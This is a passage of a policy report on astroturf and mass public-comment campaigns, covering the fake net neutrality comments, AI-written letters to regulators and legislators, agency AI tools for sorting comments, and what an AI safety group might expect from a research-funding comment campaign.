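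## When does a campaign backfire as astroturf?

Critics sometimes accuse a comment campaign of being astroturf, meaning it has a hidden sponsor or no real supporters. The term dates from 1985, when insurance companies arranged for Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas to receive a mass of cards and letters. Bentsen said a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. Organizers worry that such an accusation will make a campaign backfire, but people use "backfire" for three different outcomes.

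In the mildest case, officials ignore the campaign and decide as they would have without it. A researcher can show this with a record of what the officials intended before the letters arrived.

Exposure as astroturf discredits a campaign if officials then discount comments they would otherwise have given some weight. An official's complaint about fake names doesn't prove this happened, because the official may have planned to ignore the comments anyway.

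A campaign harms its own cause if the policy it supports becomes less likely or less popular than it would have been without the campaign. To detect this, researchers have to measure support for the policy separately from trust in the group. Judge-Lord found that public-interest coalitions did worse when they ran campaigns, but this doesn't show that the campaigns hurt their cause, since groups may campaign hardest when they expect to lose.

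### The fake comments on net neutrality

The best-documented case of astroturf in a US docket is the FCC's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules. After a long investigation, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake.

Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported the sources of the fake comments on net neutrality. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, paid for more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million supporting the rules. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments supporting the rules, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the United States. Fake comments supporting net neutrality therefore slightly outnumbered those opposing it.

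*Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (Axios, 2021) reports that Broadband for America spent $4.2 million and hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Most of the comments were supposed to come from people signing up for something else, such as a discounted children's movie or a free trial of a male enhancement product. Next to the offer, they would see an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality. The industry's plan did not require forgery, because the company would file comments for people who accepted the invitation.

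Nearly all the lead generators made up people's consent. One copied personal details stolen in a data breach. One of the comments carried the name of a man from Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier. The companies also produced half a million fake letters to Congress.

The campaign would have been astroturf even with genuine consent, because the organizers hid the industry's role. According to Law & Crime, investigators found that the organizers wanted to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One broadband executive, himself a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments supported him. Potter had said that honest campaigns provide the same kind of political cover.

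Six companies settled with James's office, three in 2021 and three in 2023. The figures below come from Law & Crime and Insurance Journal (2023).

| Company | Fake comments or responses supplied for the 2017 campaign | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
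| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000, obtained from other companies | $85,000 |

The payments varied widely and total about $5 million, a little more than the industry spent on the campaign. Lead ID paid two cents for each response it forged, while Broadband for America spent about 49 cents for each fake comment.

James did not penalize the broadband companies. Her office found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it did not conclude that they had broken New York law. But it criticized the organizers for ignoring warning signs.

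The same contractors had forged comments in other proceedings. LCX fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management in 2017 and 2018. In all, the investigators found more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and other officials. Anyone who uses the number of comments in a docket from those years to measure public feeling may be counting some of the fake ones.

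### Why the repeal went ahead

The FCC voted for repeal on December 14, 2017, more than three years before James announced any penalties. By then, people had already found signs of fraud, and several senators had asked Pai to postpone the vote. He refused. In letters that the FCC (2018) released, he told them that the commission did not decide policy by tallying comments and had neither relied on nor cited any that only stated a position. The commissioners gave the same reason in their final order, which Decker quotes in *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal*.

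If Pai's account is accurate, the FCC ignored the mass comments on both sides, whether real or fake. That is plausible because Pai already opposed the rules. The industry may still have got some of the political cover it paid for, since a chairman can mention his many supporters in a speech without relying on them in a legal order.

Fake comments in favor of net neutrality caused more visible trouble for the side they were meant to help. Before the vote, Pai's office published a fact sheet, the FCC's *Myth vs. Fact*, to rebut the claim that commenters overwhelmingly wanted to keep the rules. Officials pointed to almost 7.6 million copies of a single sentence, nearly all sent from throwaway email addresses, and to more than 400,000 comments from one address in Russia. They gave no examples of fakes on their own side. Almost everyone who wrote a unique comment did want to keep the rules, but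 their allies now had to defend a docket full of fake comments.

This comes close to the second outcome, a discredited campaign, because Pai's office publicly used fake comments as a reason to dismiss real ones. However, officials also wrote in the fact sheet that commenting is "not an opinion poll," so they would probably have dismissed the same majority even if the docket had contained no fake comments.

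Walker, a sociologist who studies paid grassroots lobbying, argues in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality* (2021) that people in power may be willing to overlook fraud when it helps their side. He notes that the commissioners approved the repeal on a party-line vote although the fraud was becoming clear. Later events fit his view. An appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019. A Democratic majority at the FCC restored the rules in 2024, and another court struck them down in January 2025. Neither reversal resulted from the discovery of the fake comments.

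Walker mentions an earlier case that ended in a similar way. In 2009 a public affairs firm working for a pro-coal group sent members of Congress forged letters against a climate bill, in the names of local civil rights, women's and veterans' groups. The forgeries became public after the House had passed the bill, and a House committee investigated them. The Senate never passed the bill, so the coal group still got the outcome it wanted.

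In both cases, exposure embarrassed or punished contractors without changing the decision. Two cases can't show that exposure never matters, and the timing made it unlikely to affect these decisions. Agencies could at least act sooner. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, which summarizes advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), recommends that agencies let people flag comments filed falsely in their names and request their removal. The FCC had instead invited victims to file their own statements, which left the false comments in the docket.

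### What exposure does to trust

Exposure seems to reduce trust in the organization responsible. Lock and Seele gave people short descriptions of astroturfing and grassroots lobbying and asked what they thought of the organizations involved. People considered the astroturfing organization barely trustworthy or authentic, especially if they believed the practice was common, and they associated it with manipulation.

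In *Poisoning the Well*, Walker and Andrew Le found that learning about one front group makes people more suspicious of advocacy groups in general. An honest AI safety group could therefore lose credibility because of a dishonest campaign it had nothing to do with, perhaps even one run by its opponents.

Neither result shows that the cause itself suffers. *Muddying the Waters*, a set of survey experiments on foreign interference in protest movements, is better designed to answer that question because it separates people's views of a movement from their views of its cause. Someone might believe that a foreign government controls the protesters and still agree with their demands.

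In a similar study of AI safety, researchers could show all participants the same letter requesting more interpretability research, but tell only some of them that a billionaire's foundation had paid for the campaign. They could then ask everyone whether they trust the group behind the letter and, separately, whether the government should fund the research. If the participants who knew about the foundation trusted the group less but supported the research just as much, exposure would have discredited the campaigners without harming their cause.

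Astroturf can also work while it remains hidden. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed 2,353 members of the public fake online comments that supported Russian positions on three issues. The comments changed some people's opinions and made them less certain, even after a warning. A specialist who has read hundreds of submissions on one rule and knows most of the groups may be harder to fool, but these experiments did not test that.

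### How congressional offices treat organized letters

A campaign for research funding may do better to write to Congress than to an agency, so it matters how legislators' staff react to letters they know are organized. In several surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices, staff consistently rated individual letters as more influential than form letters. That rating reflects how much staff learn from a letter, and doesn't mean they consider form letters fraudulent.

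*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of about 100 senior congressional staffers, who regularly misjudged what their constituents wanted on issues such as the minimum wage and repeal of the Affordable Care Act. Staffers who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged it more.

In one experiment in the survey, staffers imagined receiving letters about a bill, and the researchers varied who had written them. Staffers tended to regard letters from employees of a large local company as more representative of constituents' opinions than letters from ordinary constituents. This is surprising because employers often organize such letters, and some employees may find it hard to refuse. The sample was small and the letters were imaginary, but the result suggests staff do not discount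 all organized mail equally. An AI safety group might get more attention by asking hospital workers or bank employees to write than by sending the same number of letters from its own members.

Legislators sometimes want organized mail. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues) used interviews and surveys of congressional staff and found that offices both respond to the opinions they receive and solicit opinions from stakeholders. A legislator who already plans to support a research program may welcome letters that she helped to prompt. She already knows the letters were organized, so disclosing it would hardly discredit them in her eyes, though it might in her opponents'.

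### Are AI safety groups posing as a public movement?

In autumn 2026, critics on the American right accused AI safety groups of something close to astroturf. Their main target was effective altruism, a philosophical movement that studies how to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) alleges a premeditated effort to build public support for a government-mandated AI slowdown through a network of political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026), published in the Washington Examiner, reported that allies of the AI company Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI's harms.

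*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that opposes online censorship, compares AI safety experts to the people who fought disinformation on social media. As evidence, it notes that one AI safety researcher once favored special measures against Donald Trump's posts, and that the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has expressed support for open borders. The foundation also objects that METR works with RAND, a research organization that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

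Those facts might give a conservative official reason to doubt the experts' neutrality, but they have little to do with astroturf. METR does not claim to represent a mass movement, and its director's views on immigration can't show whether a member of the public who sent a letter about AI was sincere.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded a large share of AI safety organizations. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of its grants, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A critic can fairly say that several groups with different names depend on the same donor, and that this donor had a stake in an AI company.

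However, the foundation publishes its grants, which is partly how critics know about them. Shared funding is evidence of coordination, but to show that a campaign was astroturf, a critic would also need evidence that it concealed its sponsor or invented its supporters.

Suppose ten nonprofits sign a comment asking for a program on AI control, and eight of them get most of their money from one foundation, which discloses the grants on its website. An official who doesn't look up the grants may mistake the comment for ten independent judgments. The groups would have hidden nothing, but they could prevent the misunderstanding by naming the funder in the comment.

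Safety groups have answered some accusations directly. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, asking about their funding, including any ties to Musk. Encode, an advocacy group that had supported California's AI safety law, said that Musk did not fund it and accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that it was reasonable to ask who funded the group.

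The groups can also point to widespread public concern. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. With that much concern, donors don't need to invent supporters. But the poll did not measure support for any particular group or research program, so a nonprofit can't claim to speak for that 63 percent.

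### Money from AI companies and investors

The AI industry faces a similar charge over much larger sums. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The center, a nonprofit that favors stricter campaign finance rules, argues that the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to avoid tight regulation.

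This money pays for election campaigns, not comments, and the center describes the donors' effort as open. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must report their donors. Dark money groups, mostly nonprofits, can spend on elections without naming their donors. If such a group also paid for a comment campaign, the public might never find out which company was behind it.

The donors also disagree with each other. Andreessen's firm and Brockman back Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single, light set of national AI rules and opposes many state laws. Its supporters say 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and does not have to disclose its donors.

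That gift makes it harder to separate safety advocacy from industry money. Critics can describe Public First Action as part of the effective altruists' network, or see the $20 million as an AI company buying influence. Neither description makes the group astroturf, because Anthropic announced the donation. The company could still benefit, though, if the resulting rules burdened its competitors more than Anthropic.

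An openly funded campaign may also last longer. In *Grassroots for Hire*, Walker found that campaigns sponsored by companies and other elites often fail when they hide their sponsors or don't find partners with their own reasons to care about the issue. One of his examples is Working Families for Wal-Mart, a group funded by the retailer that collapsed after people questioned its independence. An AI company that wants more research on robustness could openly pay a patients' group to organize letters about medical AI. Readers could then discount the company's interest and still learn what the patients think.

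Walker mentions a proposal to make companies and interest groups disclose what they spend on grassroots lobbying. Such a rule would have helped in 2017, when readers couldn't see that Broadband for America had paid for the comments, but it would not have stopped the student in California, who acted without a sponsor.

### How officials have reacted

Officials in the Trump administration have attacked effective altruism by name. According to Forlini, a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous." They objected mainly to its ideas and its influence on military policy, not to secret funding.

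These attacks may have made officials less willing to listen to groups associated with the movement, but there is little sign that they made the public less worried about AI. Forlini reports that concern appeared to grow after the attacks began, although other events in those weeks, including warnings from Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, could explain the increase.

The research has also survived so far. Michael oversees DARPA, which was recruiting universities for AI Forge in the same months, so Pentagon officials evidently don't see research on interpretability and control as part of the ideology they dislike. A request for a slowdown faces more resistance, since President Trump rejected an international slowdown soon after Altman and Amodei gave their warnings.

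Leading the Future is openly funded, which has let its opponents use its backers against it. In November 2025 the super PAC chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's law on advanced AI, as its first target in a congressional race. Bores publicized the attack and raised money by telling voters which investors wanted to defeat him. But officials who receive thousands of letters from an unfamiliar nonprofit have a harder time identifying its backers, because the comment form on Regulations.gov doesn't ask who paid for the campaign.

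## What changes when machines write and sort the comments?

The comment form has no field for who wrote the text. Agencies have long recognized organized letters by their repeated text, which also helped researchers identify many of the fake net neutrality comments of 2017. A language model can now give every supporter a differently worded letter at almost no cost, so varied wording no longer suggests that people wrote independently. Agencies use similar software to group comments and extract the distinct points in them, so campaigns have less reason to send the same point many times.

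### Early tests of machine-written letters

In October 2019, a researcher named Max Weiss had a program submit 1,001 comments written by a language model to a federal docket on Medicaid changes Idaho had proposed. He then withdrew the comments, which made up 55 percent of the docket's 1,810. Weiss reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that 108 people recruited online tried to tell a sample of them from other comments. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than guessing, even after practicing on easier examples. An official who had read hundreds of Medicaid comments might have done better, but the model was also far weaker than today's.

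In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails on six issues to about 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they report that legislators replied to GPT-3's emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students' emails. On gun control and health policy, the reply rates were virtually identical. At least one legislator grew suspicious of an email in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

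The experiment shows that in 2020 legislators' offices already had trouble deciding from the text which letters deserved an answer. It can't show whether machine-written letters change votes, because a reply is a procedural response.

Soon after ChatGPT came out, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) argued that existing safeguards made it unlikely to cause new kinds of problems for public comments on proposed rules. That view has held up in one respect, because the most serious abuse since then has been the old practice of sending letters in the names of people who never agreed to them.

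### The Southern California air-quality vote

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, considered two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while the board's agenda items usually draw fewer than half a dozen comments. The board rejected the rules 7–5.

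*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted in Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick but did not tell the newspaper who paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a utility that opposed the rules.

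Nobody has established that the emails were AI-generated, though people often describe them that way. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalizing messages but denied using them in this campaign. A Sierra Club adviser told her he was highly skeptical of the denial.

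The evidence about consent is more troubling, though thin. District staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorized emails could be from about 15 to 95 percent. People annoyed to find their names on an email may also be more likely to reply. Staff found other oddities, including an email that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

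Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored trade article that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide," but he and CiviClick sell this kind of work and have a reason to claim credit. In a later statement, Klink called the emails part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules.

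Board members had other reasons to vote no. The Trump administration's chief prosecutor in the region had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* described a fierce campaign by a coalition that included the gas utility. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many opponents worried about costs.

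Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive even if they had little effect on most members. Confirming that would require knowing how each member intended to vote before the emails arrived. The case is still the best recent sign that a large batch of messages can matter, particularly to a board that includes elected officials and rarely gets mail. That fits Judge-Lord's suggestion that officials learn most from signals they don't expect. Staff at a federal office that handles mass comments every year would probably be less surprised by another batch.

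Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders hadn't written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a paid software firm sent at least 85 letters to air regulators, whose staff later recommended delaying a rule on water heaters by a year. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron had given about $150,000 to the business group behind the letters while campaigning against the rules. The group did not say what the money was for.

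California's governor signed a law in response on September 30, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as members of the public when state and local bodies take comments, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person took part. People may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) records that two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it created barriers to participation and did little about fraud.

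Their objection has some merit. If CiviClick is telling the truth about its methods, the new ban would not have covered the Southern California emails, whether or not the senders consented, though other laws against fraud might have. The new law also does not apply to federal dockets, where a campaign for AI safety research would send most of its comments.

### Which governments use AI to sort comments?

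At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment (Society of Environmental Journalists, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). The National Law Review lists an EPA tool for finding "substantive material" in comments, which was not yet in use when the agency reported it.

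Canada's innovation ministry used language models on its AI consultation, as described earlier. The UK government has built a tool called Consult and plans to use it on major consultations. Officials won't read every response themselves, but they will check the themes and how the tool assigns responses to them.

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told Government Executive (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. Software does this faster, but it can make a consultation look more responsive than it is. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation describes a hypothetical housing agency that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyze the comments and answer them. Commenters might get more individual replies than usual without any improvement in the rule. If such replies become common, a procedural response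 will be even weaker evidence that an official considered the commenter's point.

These tools affect a batch of letters in different ways. Suppose 5,000 people send differently worded letters that all ask for more interpretability research.

| What the software does | What an official might see |
| --- | --- |
| Groups comments with matching text | Up to 5,000 separate comments |
| Extracts distinct points | One request, perhaps with a few reasons |
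| Tallies support and opposition | 5,000 comments in favor |

So repetition can still matter when machines sort the comments. A tally like the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could make volume more prominent than it was when a specialist skimmed the letters and set the duplicates aside. Campaigners usually can't find out in advance which kind of tool an agency will use.

### How often does the sorting go wrong?

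Little is public about the error rates of the agencies' own tools. The most detailed figures come from Spangher and colleagues, who built a system to study 42.3 million comments on the dockets of 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026. The system extracts the claims in each comment and links them to provisions of the rule and to the agency's responses.

People checked 50 labels from each of 11 steps in the process and found 95 percent of them accurate. That is good for a single step, but errors accumulate across steps. If a comment passes through four such steps and the errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes is about 81 percent (0.95⁴).

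Accuracy also varied by agency. The researchers scored one of their matching models from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed and false links. It scored at least 0.73 at four agencies, including the workplace safety regulator, but below 0.1 at six others, including the Department of Energy and the Food and Drug Administration. Those six low scores are uncertain because the researchers had very few correct links to check. A larger model then rechecked the likely matches. In the 2017 net neutrality docket, the full system found 88 percent of the links that an earlier researcher had recovered from the FCC's own citations.

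Rewording also makes campaign letters harder to detect. To group duplicates, Spangher and colleagues compared the text of 10.8 million comments and got 7.9 million clusters, 98.7 percent of which held a single comment. The 424 largest clusters accounted for a fifth of the comments. But their method misses letters that make the same case in different words, so some of the single comments probably came from campaigns. The researchers call reliable detection of such letters an open problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is selling a service with AI agents that it says can spot duplicates however people word them.

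Sorting mistakes matter more in a request for information than in rulemaking, where a commenter can go to court if the software overlooks a significant comment. A researcher whose proposal for an AI research plan was misfiled would probably never know. Sorting also depends on what the analyst wants. IFP and the Harvard team both used language models on the AI Action Plan docket, and they disagreed about most of the comments.

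### What the comments contain, and what models leave out

DOCKET suggests that public comments are better than their reputation. A language model labeled about 30 percent of them as showing specialized knowledge, including nearly one in ten of those from individuals. Commenters concentrate on a small share of provisions, and the other provisions that receive comments get only one or two distinct claims each. A group that comments on a neglected provision may therefore be nearly alone in doing so.

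Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. They took wording directly from about 11 percent of the comments linked to a changed provision and 26 percent of those linked to a newly added one. These percentages cover only comments that the software had already linked to changed text, so the chance that an ordinary comment changes a rule is much lower.

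The study can't show whether volume matters, because it counts a campaign of 50,000 identical letters as one comment. It also provides little evidence about research funding, because it contains no comments from NSF dockets and only 43 percent of those sent to NIST, which houses the federal AI testing center, were usable.

Spangher and colleagues then asked language models to comment on 558 proposed rules and compared their comments with people's. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a claim a person had made, although the models imitated the style of real comments much better. The table shows how the claims of one model, GPT-5 mini, differed from people's.

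| Share of claims that... | People | GPT-5 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose it outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Draw on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

A low match rate doesn't necessarily mean poor quality, because a claim that no person made could still be a good one. The models were also well behind the best available in late 2026. But the lack of personal experience matters for campaigns. The families of people with Down syndrome probably persuaded Medicare in part because they could describe what the exclusion would do to them. A supporter who lets a chatbot write her letter may leave out her own experience, which the group's lawyers couldn't have given the official.

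The benchmark tests only how models write comments. Spangher and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a model summarizing 100,000 comments would also favor procedural arguments, and so give an agency arguments its lawyers already knew. If they are right, a nurse's account of an AI system that failed on her ward could be reduced to a line about "concerns regarding reliability."

### What is a letter worth when it costs nothing?

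Officials used to be able to judge from letters what mattered to the public, partly because letters took effort to write. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote California's new law, made this point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, asking how an official can know what the public cares about if AI reduces that effort to zero.

An invented example shows how much less an official could learn from letters once AI can write them. The official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI safety research has broad public support. When letters take effort, a cause with broad support has a 50 percent chance of producing 10,000 of them, and a cause with narrow support has a 5 percent chance. If 10,000 letters arrive, the official should raise that estimate of broad support to about 71 percent. If AI raises the narrow cause's chance to 40 percent,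 the same number of letters should raise the estimate only from 20 to about 24 percent.

Once an official knows that cheating is easy, honest groups lose credibility along with dishonest ones, even if nobody is caught. An AI safety group that used AI to write its supporters' letters would have an additional problem, because critics would be eager to publicize the inconsistency.

Technical information should hold its value better. In Spangher and colleagues' tests, giving GPT-5 facts drawn from other people's comments raised the share of its claims that matched real ones from 18 to 25 percent. Telling it to write as a particular kind of commenter helped less, so the model was limited more by a lack of information than by a lack of instructions. A lab that sends NIST its unpublished test results supplies information that a model couldn't have made up convincingly and that NIST can check.

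### Identity and effort

Agencies could restore some of the value of comment counts by checking that commenters are real. The Southern California district is considering human verification for all submissions, and the Brennan Center recommends such systems where feasible, with protections for privacy and accessibility. Checking before people comment should work better than checking afterward, when only five of 172 people replied. Organizers could also record each supporter's consent and invite the agency to call a random sample. If 48 out of 50 people confirmed their letters, officials would have much better evidence than a count of 5,000 letters.

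Verification may discourage people from commenting if they have to hand over personal details. It also shows only that someone agreed to a letter, not that they care about the subject. If the broadband industry's contractors had obtained consent in 2017 instead of fabricating it, their comments could have passed an identity check.

To show that people care, a campaign needs supporters to do things that software can't do for them. Attending a hearing still takes an evening, and a hospital pharmacist who gives her name and offers to take a call from the agency accepts some inconvenience. Requests for information rarely include hearings, so supporters may have to attend a legislator's town meeting instead.

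Opinion polls are a better way for officials to learn how many people agree, and Kreps and Kriner recommend them to legislators as letters become less reliable. The results of a random-sample poll don't depend on who was organized enough to write. Pollsters could also ask about things that form letters never address, such as whether people would still want more AI safety research if the money came out of other science.

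## What could an AI safety group expect from a comment campaign?

There is no public record of an AI safety group running a mass comment campaign for research funding. A few people have posted appeals on internet forums, and several groups have submitted their own comments. Groups that mobilized many supporters directed them to legislators, journalists and street protests.

### Who has asked supporters to comment?

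The day after OSTP requested ideas for the AI Action Plan, an appeal for comments appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum (Covarrubias, 2025, *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)*). Covarrubias doubted that officials would welcome safety proposals but thought a comment was worth the small effort. He called commenting "mostly hits-based," meaning that most comments would achieve nothing and a rare one might achieve a lot. He advised readers to connect safety to American leadership and competitiveness but left them to decide what to request.

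The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit that works on AI and human rights, gave commenters more direction. In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, CAIDP told them to cite evidence and make concrete recommendations, and offered to help. It listed ten recommendations of its own, including full funding for the AI Safety Institute. It also told commenters they were entitled to a "reasoned response," but people who comment on a request for information have no such entitlement.

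In May 2025, *U.S. Government Seeks Input on National AI R&D Strategic Plan* appealed for comments on the national research plan. According to a note in it, the AI model Claude Opus wrote the appeal. It listed the official topics and filing rules and presented the comment period as a chance to steer government money toward safety, but suggested no particular program or wording. One reader replied by asking whether anyone could write a good proposal on aligning AI with all sentient beings.

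That October, a LessWrong user pointed readers to another RFI, on regulations that hinder AI. In *White House OSTP AI Deregulation Public Comment Period Ends*, the user mentioned sending a one-page comment to the Action Plan docket, where it was among some 10,000 others in an 18,480-page file. The new docket had only 243 comments by then, so a useful one might be easier to notice.

Nobody recorded how many readers acted on these appeals. The docket totals set only loose upper limits because they include comments from everyone who responded. NITRD published 333 responses about the research plan. A 2023 request about AI accountability, which forum users had also circulated, drew about 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Nobody compared what these readers requested with what officials later wrote, so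 the effect of each appeal is unknown.

Safety groups also filed comments on the Action Plan, and research funding was rarely their main request. The Center for AI Policy put security audits of advanced AI first and listed faster NSF research on explainability among its other recommendations. In *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, MIRI asked for more government expertise, coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, argued in *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* that the United States could safely build many other kinds of AI.

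### Campaigns aimed at legislators and the public

ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. When the total was about 160,000, ControlAI said about 30,000 people had sent them, or roughly five messages each, so the number of messages greatly overstates the number of supporters.

An outside evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), is a rare attempt to measure results. By May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, and its British supporters had sent more than 10,000 emails. But ControlAI also briefs lawmakers in person, and reports that about half of those it briefs later support the campaign. Without a comparison group of lawmakers who got only emails or only a briefing, nobody can tell how much the emails added.

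The Future of Life Institute has asked the public to sign a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. In February 2026 activists began an $8 million advertising campaign for AI regulation, which *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) attributed to the institute. PauseAI, which wants an international pause on advanced AI, also appeals to the public. In 2026 its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked people to contact journalists and legislators and to join protests, but his appeal did not mention dockets.

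PauseAI's Australian volunteers email members of parliament and share the replies they get. One volunteer wrote in the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that the group was still setting up ways to track which actions work. The same volunteer recalled a politician's aide claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. Another volunteer's single letter to a Tasmanian member led to the offer of a meeting. A few letters may have a large effect on an office that otherwise gets none about AI, but a meeting is still a procedural response.

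### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, a group has $100,000 and 30 days to respond to a request for information (RFI) on the national AI research plan. The group wants the plan to call for a $30 million program on AI control. A third of that money would pay for work that scientists would do anyway, which leaves $20 million of additional research. The group values this research at its cost and ignores what else the government might have bought. All figures here and in the table are made up.

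The group could spend its budget in three ways:

- It could advertise and email until 20,000 supporters send a form letter.
- It could recruit 25 different organizations, such as a hospital association, an insurer and several university labs, and help each write a technical comment with its own evidence.
- It could help eight of those organizations comment, then spend the rest of the money asking members of the appropriations committees to support the program.

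The net value of each campaign is the chance that it changes the plan's wording, times the chance that funding follows, times the value of the research, minus the campaign's cost and the expected damage to the group's reputation. If officials already meant to include the program, the campaign gets no credit for the wording.

| | 20,000 form letters | 25 technical comments | 8 comments plus appropriators |
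| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of changing the words | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Chance that money follows | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Value of the research | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected benefit | $10,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected reputational loss | $20,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Net value | −$110,000 | −$52,000 | $15,000 |
| Break-even chance of changing the words | 12% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

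The third campaign has an expected benefit of 0.03 × 0.20 × $20 million = $120,000. To break even, the group needs at least about a 2.6 percent chance of changing the words, which is $105,000 ÷ (0.20 × $20 million).

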